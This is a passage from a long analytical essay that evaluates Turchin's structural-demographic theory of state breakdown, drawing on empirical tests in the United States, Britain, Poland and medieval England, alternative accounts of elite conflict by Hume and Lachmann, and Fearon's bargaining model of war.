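This is a strong argument against blaming the fall in wages mainly on the number of workers, but a weaker one against the rest of the theory. The 63 percent explains why some groups did worse than others, not why the typical wage fell behind GDP. Turchin's wage equation also includes the demand for labour and the political and cultural forces that affect pay, so he could treat automation as a fall in demand. A wealth pump driven by automation would still make workers relatively poorer and owners richer.

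Her second test goes to the centre of elite overproduction. When she examined the data and code behind the 2020 assessment, she found that both elite series were simulated from the relative wage, and that the assessment had not compared them with actual elites. So she replaced the simulated series with measured ones:

| Quantity | In Turchin's model | Georgescu's measure | What she found |
|---|---|---|---|
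| Elite income | Peaks around 1987, then falls steeply | Share of income going to the top fifth of households | Rises steadily |
| Elite numbers | Rise | Share of households with more than $150,000 a year, in 2020 dollars | Rise |
| Elite numbers, second measure | Rise | Law students per 10,000 people | Level until 2009, then fall |

The disagreement over income matters most, because Georgescu found no sign of the fall that Turchin's model predicts. When she put the household measures into the formula for Ψ, the index stayed flat over the whole period, whereas Turchin's rises steeply after 2010. When she used data on law students and law graduates' pay, which she had only from 2006, the index was also mostly flat, apart from a peak in 2010.

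Georgescu's measures are also inconsistent, because she lets the elite grow when she counts it but fixes its size at the top fifth when she measures its income. If a million more people become rich, the top fifth does not get bigger, so newcomers cannot dilute its income in the way the theory predicts. A fair test would follow the average income of a group that can grow.

An income of $150,000 is also a low threshold. Two experienced nurses can earn that between them, and they have no more power over other people than their neighbours do. The threshold is fixed in real terms, so ordinary economic growth lifts more households over it every decade.

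The flat index is also hard to reconcile with the household data. Georgescu says it stays flat because rising elite incomes outweigh rising elite numbers. But in the census figures, the top fifth's share of income rose only from about 44 percent in the late 1960s to about 52 percent in 2020, while the share of households above $150,000 grew several times over. Dividing the household share by the income share should give a steeply rising EMP, though she may have rescaled the series first. Her article also swaps the symbols for elite numbers and elite income between the formula and the description of the graphs, which may be only a labelling error. Until somebody repeats the calculation, the flat household index is weaker evidence than the comparison of simulated with measured incomes.

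The law students are a fairer choice, since Turchin has used the same measure. Law enrolment also seems to respond to elite incomes, a feedback that his equation lacks. Pay per law graduate fell after the 2008 crisis, to 75 percent of its earlier level in 2011, and enrolment fell too. By 2019 pay per graduate had risen to 154 percent of the earlier level. It looks as though young people noticed the profession was overcrowded and went elsewhere, which eased the crowding.

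Georgescu's third test measures how well the theory's variables account for unrest. She compared the number of American demonstrations with the relative wage, government debt, the share of people in their twenties, and distrust of the government. Together, these four variables explained about 18 percent of the variation in demonstrations. She concludes that a model this weak may help people understand unrest but is of limited use for forecasting it.

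She had to leave the elite variables out, so the 18 percent doesn't measure how much elites matter. Those variables were derived from the relative wage and moved almost exactly in step with it, so no regression could have separated their effects. The figure also covers the yearly number of demonstrations, which depends heavily on triggers, whereas Turchin claims to forecast decades. A slow pressure could explain much of the difference between the 1960s and the 1990s even if it explained little of the difference between 1967 and 1968.

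Turchin could answer the main finding by arguing that ε indicates competition rather than typical income, so the top fifth could grow richer as a group even as most of its members fell behind the very richest. This is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence. It is also hard to see what income data would count against the simulated fall if rising elite incomes do not.

Georgescu also thinks Turchin's 2010 letter was backwards in advising against expanding higher education beyond what the economy could absorb. She argues that the premium employers pay for skills has grown, and that more graduates would narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled pay. Her argument is good about earnings, but it does not address competition for political office, which more degrees would not relieve.

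### Britain since 1960

Ortmans and colleagues applied Turchin's framework to Britain from 1960 to 2015. Their clearest result was for ordinary people, whose mass mobilization potential rose from the 1960s to the 1980s, along with an index of strikes, riots and other unrest. Mobilization potential declined for more than a decade from 1989, and unrest began to fall about three years after it did. Mobilization potential started rising again in the early 2000s, unrest followed three or four years later, and both increased sharply after 2009.

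MMP matched a five-year moving average of unrest much better than the yearly figures. Ortmans and colleagues expected this, since MMP changes slowly and outbreaks are sudden. They say it can forecast more trouble in the coming years but not in any particular year. But smoothing also makes unrelated series look more alike. The two curves rose, fell and rose again over 55 years, so there are two or three turning points to compare, and the researchers chose the lag after seeing both curves.

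The elite part of the British study has the same weakness that Georgescu found in the American one. It derives the number of elites from changes in the relative wage, and elite income from wages and elite numbers. The study supports the result with facts about the real elite, such as the growth of finance and the law after Margaret Thatcher's reforms, and the stagnation of bankers' bonuses after 2008. The stagnation is some evidence that elite incomes came under pressure, because bankers in London made up 28 percent of the top 1 percent of British earners in 2008. But the cause appears to be a financial crisis and new rules on pay, rather than a slow increase in the number of rich people.

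Ortmans and colleagues also attribute much of the fall in the relative wage to government policy. Union membership and welfare spending had held up the wages of low-paid workers until the 1970s, but Thatcher's governments weakened the unions and deregulated markets. Rising immigration and the baby boom added workers at the same time. The British record therefore fits the idea of a wealth pump better than it fits population pressure alone. It also fits a simpler account in which people protest when they are young, live in cities and feel underpaid.

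### Poland with real and simulated elites

Poland has better data on its elites than most countries because its national statistics office publishes pay by occupation every two years. Stachowiak and Pasek used these data to count the elite directly. They included managers, senior officials, doctors, lawyers, professors and financial experts, plus a tenth of the people in occupations such as engineering, marketing, journalism and art. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but their totals came close to those a Polish sociologist had reached by a different method.

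They then ran Turchin's equation on Polish wages and compared the simulated elite with the observed one. The equation needs a starting value, so they assumed that the elite was 10 percent of the population in 1990. The simulated elite then shrank to 2 percent by 2020. When they started from 10 percent in 2020 and worked backwards, they got about 22 percent in 1998. When they set the simulated elite to match the observed one in 1998, it fell below zero by 2020.

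The results depend heavily on μ₀, which sets how strongly mobility responds to wages. Turchin used 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth, and he gives little explanation for the fiftyfold difference. Stachowiak and Pasek used 0.1. A smaller value would have kept the Polish elite within possible limits, but the result would then have mostly reflected the analyst's starting value. They conclude that the equation cannot describe the elite share over long periods unless it is changed, and that its sensitivity makes it hard to apply to other countries.

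The index that used simulated elites, calculated from incomplete data going back to 1950, matched the fall of communism in 1989 remarkably well. But the same calculation put elites at 93 percent of the Polish population in the 1990s, and no society consists almost entirely of elites. A correct date is weak evidence for a mechanism if an absurd version of the mechanism can also produce it, which is a reason to be cautious about the American forecast as well.

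Part of the agreement probably comes from the other factors. An unusually large generation of Poles was in its twenties around the time of Solidarity, the trade union movement that opposed the communist government. Another large generation reached that age around 2006, and there was no revolt. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that many of these young people had emigrated. Poland joined the European Union in 2004, and the share of emigrants who were in their twenties rose from 20 percent to more than 40 percent. The formula has no term for emigration, so an analyst who relied on it would have expected unrest from young people who had left the country.

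### Two tests in thirty-five works

If researchers had tested the index many times, one doubtful forecast and one disputed refutation would not matter much. They have mostly applied it instead. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in Turchin's wider field, the mathematical study of history that he calls cliodynamics. Structural-demographic theory was the main subject of 35. They classified them as follows:

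| Type of work | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications to particular cases | 16 |
| Theoretical or secondary works | 11 |
| Computational or methodological works | 4 |
| Formal models | 2 |
| Tests of the theory | 2 |

Of the two tests, Georgescu's article found against the theory, and the 2020 assessment of the forecast, by Turchin and a close collaborator, found in its favour. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos complain that most of the applications report a good fit without saying what would have counted as a bad one, or which other explanations their authors considered. More than half of the 35 works appeared in *Cliodynamics*, the field's own journal.

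Counting only two tests is a little harsh and depends on how the reviewers define a test. They classified the Polish study as an application, although it produced some of the most damaging evidence against the elite equation. They did the same with the Chilean study, which estimated from the data how much elites mattered. They also did not search Russian databases, so they think their count misses part of this tradition. Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring, and argue that predicting past events from data not used to build the theory is a legitimate way to test it.

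Geologists and evolutionary biologists do work like that, and the argument is sound in principle. But the list includes only crises, so researchers could find high pressure in every case and still not know how often the same pressure leads to no crisis. A better test would include countries that had no crisis and fix the weights and the definition of the elite in advance.

Stachowiak and Pasek calculated the political stress index for Poland, a country that was not in the middle of a revolution, using both observed and simulated elites. The two versions moved very differently over the years, but neither indicated a revolt in the near future, even though Stachowiak and Pasek saw social unrest and a decline of democracy there. A Polish uprising in the next few years would count against both versions.

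## Why crises recur, and why some pass without breakdown

Agrarian states that broke down often recovered, only to break down again a few generations later. Turchin and Nefedov explain the repetition with the secular cycle, which they divide into four phases. Alexander (2016), in *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles*, summarizes the phases before testing the theory on English records:

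1. Expansion: land is plentiful, the population grows and the state gets stronger.
2. Stagflation: growth slows as land runs short. Prices and rents rise and wages fall, so landowners prosper and their numbers increase.
3. Crisis: elites fight over an economy that has stopped growing, the state often collapses, and the population falls.
4. Depression: strong rulers restore order for a time, but civil war keeps returning.

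The depression phase is the hardest to explain, because a fall in population removes the original cause of popular misery. *The Size of the Medieval Economy* (Broadberry 2024) finds that England's total output fell sharply after the Black Death, but average living standards rose because the population fell even more.

The same conditions that helped the surviving peasants hurt their landlords, who had fewer tenants and had to pay more for labour. There were also too many landlords for the remaining peasants to support, and in Turchin's account such a surplus takes generations to disappear. Meanwhile, a lord who cannot live on his rents can try to take land or office from another lord, so disorder lasts until the number of elites has fallen too.

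### England after the Black Death

Turchin and Nefedov's chapter *Medieval England* puts the population at about 6 million in 1300 and between 2 and 2.5 million in 1450. Real wages in the countryside more than tripled between the 1310s and the 1430s. At one Norfolk manor, meat made up 4 percent of the value of harvest workers' food in 1256 and 30 percent in 1387.

The chapter also collects historians' estimates of elite numbers. Dividing them by the population shows how crowded the elite became:

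| | About 1300 | About 1400 | About 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 6 million | 2.5 million | 2.25 million |
| Noble families | 136 | 102 | 61 |
| Noble families per million people | 23 | 41 | 27 |
| Knights and esquires | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| Knights and esquires per million people | 500 | 960 | 580 |

Both groups shrank between 1300 and 1400 and again by 1500, but in the century of the Black Death the rest of the population shrank much faster. Relative to the population, the elite had nearly doubled by 1400 and almost returned to its earlier level by 1500, which is the pattern the theory requires.

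Some of these figures are more reliable than others. A family counts as noble if the king had summoned its head to Parliament, so the historian K. B. McFarlane could count noble families from the summonses. The population figures for 1400 and 1500 are interpolated between rough estimates for other years. Some historians think England had only 4.25 million people in 1300. If so, the number of knights and esquires relative to the population rose by about a third rather than doubling. For the lesser gentry in the fourteenth century, one estimate is 9,000 to 10,000 and another is about twice that. Turchin and Nefedov settle on a peak of 15,000, partly because they expect landholders to have multiplied as fast as everyone else.

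The timing is less favourable to the theory. The Wars of the Roses, in which the houses of Lancaster and York fought for the throne, lasted from 1455 to 1485. The number of noble families had halved before then, from 147 in 1350 to 73 in 1425, and was still 73 in 1450. The average income of the greatest lords had risen from £668 in 1300 to £881 in 1436, enough to buy about 30 percent more grain. This overstates the gain, because grain was cheap by then and servants were not. England had also been fairly calm when the elite was most crowded. On Alexander's index, instability averaged 1.49 between 1330 and 1420 and 3.12 in the rest of the period from 1315 to 1485.

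A defender could say that the pressure came from the lesser landowners, whom the great lords recruited into private armies. This is possible, but there is little evidence about their finances. Mittelzeit's *economic cycles* (2019) uses wine, which only the gentry drank, as a sign of the gentry's decline. Imports from France fell from 20,000 casks a year around 1300 to 5,000 by 1460. But the population had also fallen by around 60 percent, and in 1453 England had lost Gascony, where the wine came from.

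### How the surplus nobles disappeared

The Wars of the Roses did not wipe out noble families any faster than peace had, even though victors had become more likely to kill high-born opponents. Before the fourteenth century they had rarely done so, but between 1327 and 1483 four kings died in prison or disappeared after being deposed, and a fifth fell in battle in 1485. Between 1450 and 1500 about a quarter of noble families died out every 25 years, the same as in the early fourteenth century. A lord who died in battle often had a son or brother to succeed him.

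Parliament removed some families from the elite by attainder, an act that declared a defeated lord a traitor, confiscated his land and barred his heirs from inheriting. But later kings reversed many attainders, often to win a family's loyalty.

The number of noble families fell mainly because kings summoned fewer new ones. From 1300 to 1350, an average of 54 families joined the nobility and 48 died out every 25 years. From 1350 to 1425, the averages were 19 and 44. This complicates the theory's account, because a summons to Parliament was itself an elite position. A rich knight who was never summoned was still there, and may have been the kind of frustrated aspirant the theory describes. McFarlane's count therefore measures how many elite positions there were at least as much as how many people wanted them.

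Downward mobility affected far more people. The number of knights and esquires fell by 1,100 between 1400 and 1500, as high wages and a shortage of tenants made it harder to live as a gentleman. This decline is the best evidence that a surplus disappeared. But the estimates are a century apart, so they cannot show whether it came before the wars ended, and helped end them, or afterwards.

Inheritance records for some 8,000 landholders show that their families failed to replace themselves for about a century after the Black Death, with the worst period around 1400. The families began to grow again after 1450, just before the heaviest fighting. If a surplus of landowners caused the wars, births and deaths were no longer reducing that surplus when the wars began.

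### France in the same period

France had the same plague and, in Turchin and Nefedov's chronology, a parallel cycle. But France had no settled equivalent of the English summons to Parliament, so there is no comparable national list of noble families. The comparison must rely mainly on the dates of wars.

From 1407, the Armagnac and Burgundian factions of the French nobility fought a civil war for control of the mentally ill Charles VI. The Burgundians made peace with his son Charles VII in 1435, and by 1453 Charles VII had driven the English out of all of France except Calais. English nobles went to war with each other two years later.

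A surplus of nobles could explain this sequence. The long war in France gave ambitious Englishmen land, pay and ransoms, while the battles of Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt killed large numbers of French nobles. England's defeat ended these opportunities for its own surplus nobles.

Public finance explains the sequence about as well as the number of nobles does. Charles VII collected regular taxes and in 1445 created a standing cavalry, which gave well over a thousand nobles permanent pay. English tax revenue declined from the late fourteenth century until after 1485. French nobles still revolted in 1440 and 1465, so the French recovery was less smooth than the cycle's dates suggest. Without counts of the nobility, nobody can tell whether France became calmer because it had fewer nobles or because the king could afford to employ them.

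### The fifty-year wave

Turchin finds a shorter cycle of about fifty years within the long one. Rome had outbreaks of violence in 133 BC, from 91 to 82 BC and from 49 to 27 BC. Slate Star Codex describes these as forty years apart. In medieval England, major rebellions began in 1173, 1215, 1263 and 1321.

In *Age of Discord II*, Peter Turchin describes collecting records of 1,590 riots, lynchings and acts of terrorism in the United States between 1780 and 2010. He used spectral analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves, and found a long wave with a fifty-year wave on top of it. However, the shorter wave's three peaks, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, give only two intervals. Another peak should have come around 1820, but he describes that period as peaceful.

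He calls this the fathers-and-sons cycle. Isegoria's *As Turchin et al. developed cliodynamics, they found that two trends dominate* reproduces a version in which one generation responds violently to an injustice, its sons live with the consequences and avoid political violence, and the grandsons, who don't remember those consequences, turn to violence again.

People are born every year, so it isn't obvious why a whole country should move through these stages together. Turchin explains this with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Most people start out naive, and some become radicals through contact with other radicals. As violence gets worse, many radicals tire of it and become moderates, who restrain everyone else. A bad civil war produces moderates of all ages at once. Over the following decades they die, naive people replace them, and radicalism can spread again.

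The mechanism is sensible, but there are no surveys of medieval barons or Roman senators to show that memories of violence restrained them. The cycle's length also varies a good deal. Alexander analysed English conflicts from 850 to 1873 and found that the strongest wave was about 79 years long, nearer to three generations than two. He still identifies it with the fathers-and-sons cycle but attributes the outbreaks to weak kings, especially those who came to the throne as children, and there is no reason to expect such successions at regular intervals.

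### Four crises that passed

Some states under pressure had riots and assassinations but no civil war or collapse. Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, examine four of them. (Turchin is again one of the authors.)

| Case | Pressure | Effect on positions and aspirants | What elites gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 494–287 BC | Population more than tripled; farmers fell into debt bondage; patricians monopolized high office | New office of tribune; plebeians later gained access to the highest posts; colonies offered land | Their monopoly of office, some land and some debts owed to them |
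| England, 1819–1838 | Low wages and crowded cities; rising university enrolment | Careers and land overseas; wider franchise from 1832 | Some of their control over Parliament |
| Russia, 1855–1881 | Serfdom; costly wars; conflict between nobles and the crown | Larger bureaucracy, but also more schooling | Serf labour, in return for payments from the freed serfs |
| United States, 1914–1939 | Violent strikes; inequality; more millionaires | Stricter university admissions; larger federal government | Higher taxes and wages; later, union bargaining rights |

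The body of the study dates the American case from 1914 to 1939, so the abstract's "late 20th to early 21st centuries" is evidently a slip. Even the dates in the body are unusual, since historians normally end the Progressive Era around 1914. Hoyer and colleagues chose them to begin with the labour violence of the 1910s and include the New Deal reforms.

Rome fits the theory best. Its reforms helped poor farmers and gave ambitious plebeians a share of the offices they had been fighting for. The patricians had a strong reason to compromise because Rome was at war in almost every decade and needed plebeian soldiers. But wealthy Romans later took over much of the land intended for ordinary citizens, and political violence returned in 133 BC.

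The study dates the end of England's crisis to 1838, when reformers published the People's Charter, which demanded votes for all men. But most Chartist unrest came later. Alexander describes the disturbances of 1842 as the worst in Britain between the French Revolution and 1848. In 1848 about 150,000 people gathered in London to support a petition, which Parliament ignored. The government broke up the remaining conspiracies with spies and mass arrests. Reform may well have kept the middle classes on the government's side, but repression also helped to avert a revolution.

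Russia is a poor example of a crisis that passed without breakdown. The emancipation of the serfs damaged many landowners, and the number of noble estates fell by 8.4 percent between 1862 and 1877. Many peasants ended up with less or worse land than before. Radicals assassinated Alexander II in 1881, and the dynasty fell in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues themselves say the crisis was arguably only delayed.

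In the United States, some of the richest men supported concessions. J. P. Morgan encouraged Theodore Roosevelt to seek a compromise in the coal strike of 1902, and Henry Ford doubled his factory workers' pay in 1914. Congress restricted immigration in 1924, which limited the labour supply. Leading universities also tightened admissions in the 1920s, largely on class and ethnic grounds. According to the study, this slowed elite overproduction.

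That last point seems to conflict with the rest of the theory. The Roman patricians' exclusion of newcomers is supposed to have been a cause of rebellion, but here a similar exclusion is part of the solution. Both could be true if the effect of exclusion depends on when it happens. A boy who never gets into Harvard may form other ambitions, while a man who has spent twenty years preparing for office has already committed himself. The study has no evidence on what happened to the rejected applicants.

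### Can the theory fail a test?

The four cases come from a collection of 168 historical crises, and Hoyer and colleagues say they chose them because the outcomes were mild. This is a reasonable way to look for possible explanations, but it cannot show that reform prevented breakdown. That would require comparing them with states that made similar reforms and broke down anyway. All four states had also expanded their territory in the preceding decades, which gave them resources that a more constrained government might not have had.

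Jehn reports in *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis* that about half of the crises in the larger collection led to some kind of civil war and only about 5 percent to collapse. Reforms followed in 65 percent of cases with a revolution and 23 percent of those without one.

In *State Crisis Theory*, Hartley (2024) distinguishes why crises happen from why they end differently. Structural-demographic theory mainly addresses why they happen. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) found that the consequences of 168 crises were largely unpredictable and uncorrelated with each other. If high pressure can lead to civil war, a palace coup or a successful reform, none of these outcomes counts against the theory.

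The theory could still fail if high pressure regularly led to nothing at all, but such a failure is hard to distinguish from an averted crisis. *Crises Averted* mentions that religious rivalry among the ruling families of Medang, an eighth-century Indonesian kingdom, stayed so peaceful that many historians do not see a crisis there. Critics could count Medang as a failed prediction, but defenders could reply that its rulers averted a crisis.

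The case studies themselves contain a better defence of the theory. It holds that breakdown requires popular hardship, elite competition and fiscal distress together, and at least one was weak in most of these cases. Rome showed little sign of fiscal distress. In England fiscal distress was a minor factor, and the study describes fierce competition within the elite as mostly absent. Russia's nobles were fairly united, and American public debt was low, although the government also had little revenue. On this reading, the states avoided breakdown because the full combination never occurred, which is what the theory predicts.

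Hoyer and colleagues instead conclude that all three pressures were growing in each case and that elites' responses made the difference. But they did not calculate the political stress index for any of the four, and they acknowledge that the pressure may have been lower than in states that broke down. Calculating the index would test the defence, since a high index in all four cases would count against it.

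### Are the cycles really there?

A sceptic can object that anyone who looks for a cycle in two or three centuries of patchy records will find one. The dates are flexible. Turchin and Nefedov begin England's medieval cycle around 1150, while Alexander begins it in 1070, so it lasted either 335 or 415 years. Their next chapter, *Early Modern England*, ends the following cycle in 1730 but allows for 1750, while Alexander prefers 1690.

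Alexander also checked whether the second half of each cycle, when the state should be weak, had more internal conflict than the first. It did in all four English cycles he identified, but the difference was not statistically significant in any one of them. For the two cycles Turchin and Nefedov described, the combined result was just significant with his dates and just short of significance with theirs.

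The result for all four cycles was much stronger (p < 0.013), but he had partly used the record of conflict to date the two cycles he added, so their unstable halves were bound to contain a lot of conflict. For example, he began the unstable half of the most recent cycle with the mutinies and invasion scares of 1797 and ended it in 1850, when the disturbances had died down.

His spectral analysis found no wave as long as a secular cycle. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds, because the cycles are supposed to vary in length and the method is best at finding regular ones. A thousand years also contain only about four cycles, too few to establish a pattern or rule one out.

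The best statistical support comes from population data. Alexander fitted a simple model in which a strong state increases the number of people the land can support, and a large population eventually exhausts the state's resources. With six adjustable numbers, the model matched English population from 1086 to 1750 with an average error of 4.6 percent. An ordinary curve needed ten to fit about as well. The model also relied on cycle dates he had chosen, but it is still a fairly compact description of the record. It leaves out elites, so its fit can't show whether a surplus of nobles prolonged the disorder.

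Rome shows how much the dating of phases can vary. Citing Turchin and Nefedov, Alexander dates the Republic's expansion phase from 350 to 180 BC, while *Crises Averted* puts Rome in crisis until 287 BC. Anyone comparing conflict in expansions with conflict in crises would have to decide how to classify the 63 years of overlap.

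## Elite conflict that does not depend on surplus numbers

Members of an elite can fight each other even when there are enough positions for all of them. They may disagree about religion, support rival families, or draw their incomes from institutions that compete for the same taxpayers. If quarrels like these can break a state, a surplus of aspirants is at most one cause among several.

### Hume on faction

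The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Parties in General* (1741), divided factions into personal ones, based on friendship or enmity, and real ones, based on a difference of interest, principle or affection. He thought factions of interest the most reasonable, such as those of nobles and commoners who share power under a badly balanced constitution. Factions of principle form when people disagree about religion or about which family has the right to rule. By affection he meant loyalty to a ruler or a family, often felt by people who have never met them and can expect nothing from them.

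Hume thought most factions had mixed motives. In religious conflicts the followers fight for a principle, but the priests who lead them have an interest in the outcome. Factions can also outlive their causes. In medieval Italy the Guelfs supported the pope and the Ghibellines the emperor, yet a pope eventually sided with the Ghibellines against the emperor.

Factional conflict does not require a shortage of posts. Hume gives the example of a feud between two Roman voting tribes, the Pollia and the Papiria. The Pollia had once voted to execute the men of Tusculum and enslave their families. The Tusculans survived and later voted in the Papiria, which hardly ever supported a candidate from the Pollia for nearly three hundred years.

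But that feud never went beyond elections, and Hume exaggerated the damage factions do. He blamed two groups of chariot-racing supporters for ruining the Byzantine Empire, which lasted nine centuries after their worst riot, in 532. Like a constant shortage of posts, a constant readiness to form factions can't explain why breakdowns happen when they do.

In a companion essay, *Of the Parties of Great Britain*, Hume argued that the crown gives its posts to people whose principles favour monarchy. Ambitious men who are passed over then join the party most suspicious of royal power and push its views further than is sensible. Hume thought that differences of principle would hardly ever become dangerous without such differences of interest. The men passed over resemble Turchin's counter-elites, but they join a dispute that already exists, and the crown could create them by favouring one party,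 even if the number of candidates never grew.

### Lachmann's rival institutions

The American sociologist Richard Lachmann (1956–2021) explained elite conflict by the institutions that elites already control. In his theory, each elite runs its own institution for extracting resources from the people below it. A church collects tithes, a crown collects taxes and a landlord collects rent. They may all depend on the same peasants, so one elite's gain is often another's loss. Conflict therefore depends on how many such institutions exist and who controls them, rather than on how many people belong to each elite.

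Lachmann's main example is England, covered in *From Manor to Market* (1987). At the start of the sixteenth century, the crown, the church and the great lords each had a hold on the countryside. Henry VIII broke the church's power and took the monasteries' land. He didn't want the great lords to get it, so he weakened them in the counties too. This mostly helped the gentry, the lesser landowners, who were left with few local rivals. To stop the crown from reclaiming land and income, they enclosed common land and ended tenants' customary rights. The crown was now supreme nationally but had little power in the counties, and Lachmann thought this was why it lost the civil war of the 1640s.

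Goldstone attributes the English Civil War largely to population growth. In Lachmann's account, Henry VIII had removed the elites between the crown and the gentry, and the conflict could have followed even if the number of gentlemen had not grown.

French kings could not defeat their clergy and great lords, so they created large numbers of offices and used them to set elites against each other. In January 1648 the government, desperate for money, created twelve more posts for masters of requests, a group of senior legal officials. The existing masters went on strike because the new posts would make their own less valuable, and within months the high courts were leading a revolt, the Fronde. The first rebels already had secure positions, and one of their complaints was that the king had created too many. If a shortage of positions were the main danger, creating so many offices should have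 calmed France.

Lachmann's later book, *Capitalists in Spite of Themselves* (2000), added Spain, the Netherlands and Florence. Goldstone rejected its claim that elite conflict drives social change, but he was arguing mainly about why Europe's economy took off, not why states break down. A more serious problem is that Lachmann described a chain of conflicts whose outcome nobody could have foreseen. This may be true of England, but it leaves little to test, whereas Turchin's index can produce forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

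### Why factions fight when they could bargain

Rival interests alone don't explain fighting, because fighting destroys part of what the rivals want. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states know beforehand that a war will be destructive, so they should prefer a settlement that reflects its likely result without the destruction. The same reasoning applies to factions in a country whose government is too weak to make them keep their agreements.

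Suppose two factions contest a prize worth 1. The first would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The first can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight and the second 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8, so the fight wastes 0.2. Any division that gives the first faction between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. In general, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, where p is the first faction's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts the two sides would lose by fighting.

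Such a range always exists if fighting is destructive, the factions don't enjoy gambling and they can divide the prize. Neither anger among the losers nor a strong desire to win removes it. Explaining a civil war therefore requires identifying what kept the two sides from finding a deal or trusting it.

The factions may be unable to find a settlement because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If the first faction puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and the second puts its own at 0.55, they will demand at least 0.65 and 0.45, which add up to 1.1, more than there is to divide. Neither will believe what the other says about its strength, because each has a reason to exaggerate. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain how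 it might win without giving away its plans.

A faction can also risk war knowingly. Suppose the first faction makes a final demand without knowing whether a fight would cost the second 0.1 or 0.3, and thinks the higher cost has a 60 percent chance. The second would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but it would accept a demand for 0.9 only if its cost were 0.3, and otherwise it would fight. Fighting is worth 0.5 to the first faction, so the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 on average. That is more than the 0.7 it could get safely, so it does better by taking a 40 percent risk of war. The second can't prevent this just by announcing that it is willing to fight, because it would say so whatever its cost was.

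Fearon had some doubts about how much secret military strength matters in practice. If it mattered a lot, a government facing a stubborn opponent should lower its estimate of its own chance of winning. He knew of no clear case of a government doing this in an international crisis, though governments often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. Leaders who misjudge their relative strength may simply be reasoning badly.

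### When a promise is not enough

Factions that agree about everything, including who would win, may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. An advantage to attacking first can make any bargain unsafe. Suppose the first faction would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if it waited for the other to attack, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.10 of what they are dividing. The first faction will attack unless peace gives it a share of at least 0.65. The second will attack unless the first gets at most 0.55. No division satisfies both, although many would leave both better off than a fight.

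An expected shift in strength can also rule out a deal. Suppose the prize produces an income every year, and each year's income is worth 90 percent as much as the previous year's, so this year's income is a tenth of the prize's total value. A fight costs each side the same amount. The first faction's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will rise to 0.8 next year and stay there.

From next year, the second faction could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a fight, so the first can demand 0.9 of the income. The most it can offer in return for peace is the whole of this year's income. The second faction compares two options:

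- Accepting the offer gives it 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the total value.
- Fighting now gives it 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

It therefore fights. A permanent division of 0.6 to 0.4 would be better for both, but once the first faction is stronger, nothing will hold it to that division. In these units, Fearon's condition for war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the first faction's chances now and later, δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, and c is the second faction's cost. With δ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, a rise from 0.6 to about 0.68 is enough. The declining faction doesn't need to fear an attack. It goes to war because of the peace terms it would have to accept later.

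The secession of the American South fits this pattern fairly well. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone in the states where it existed, and in March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment to protect it there. Seven states had already seceded. Their leaders could see that the North was growing faster, and they had little reason to trust that it would keep such promises once it was stronger. In this explanation, the North's growth mattered because it changed the balance of power, whether or not any northerner was frustrated in his career.

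Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon considers this a possible but weak reason for war, because rivals can usually pay the loser, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate building contracts. The ruling families of Dutch cities signed "contracts of correspondence" to divide offices among themselves, although Lachmann thought these agreements tied up resources the Dutch needed to defend their trade against Britain.

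A lottery weighted 60 to 40 would give the two factions, on average, 0.6 and 0.4 of the prize's value, which is better for both than fighting. But the loser would get nothing and could still expect something from a fight, so it would be tempted to ignore the result. It therefore makes sense to treat indivisible prizes as a problem of trust, as Powell (2006) does, rather than as a separate cause of war. Clear rules of succession work much like a lottery whose result everyone has agreed to accept.

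This weakens one step in the theory of elite overproduction, because a shortage of posts doesn't show that the winners cannot compensate the losers.

Fearon's argument also leaves room for a surplus of aspirants to matter. He concedes that secrecy and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why war breaks out at one time and not another. Something else must change the terms of the bargain. For example, frustrated men with little to lose are cheap to recruit, which lowers the cost of fighting. If each side's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, and a small misjudgement can put an offer outside it. Bankruptcy also changes the terms, because a bankrupt government can neither enforce a deal nor pay compensation.

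The model also treats each side as a single person. Real factions have leaders and followers, and a leader who expects others to die in the fighting may give little weight to the losses. If he makes a deal, ambitious followers who get nothing from it can desert him for someone who promises more. A surplus of aspirants would probably make such desertion more common.

### Three models with fixed numbers

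Physicists and mathematicians have built models in which elite conflict keeps returning even though the number of contenders never changes. *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2013) presents the first of them. Every faction starts each round with the same resources and decides whether to accept the political order or rebel. Factions that accept it pool their resources and divide them in proportion to their power. Rebels keep their own resources, minus a penalty. Each faction's power then grows with the resources it received, and rebels gain some extra power.

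While all the factions cooperate, the strong ones get more than they put in and become stronger. Each faction's distance from the average grows exponentially until the weakest would do better by rebelling. In an example with four factions, each brings 0.25 to the pool and a rebel loses 0.05, so a faction rebels when its share falls below 0.20.

| | Leader | Faction B | Faction C | Faction D | Total |
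|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 0.395 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 1.00 |
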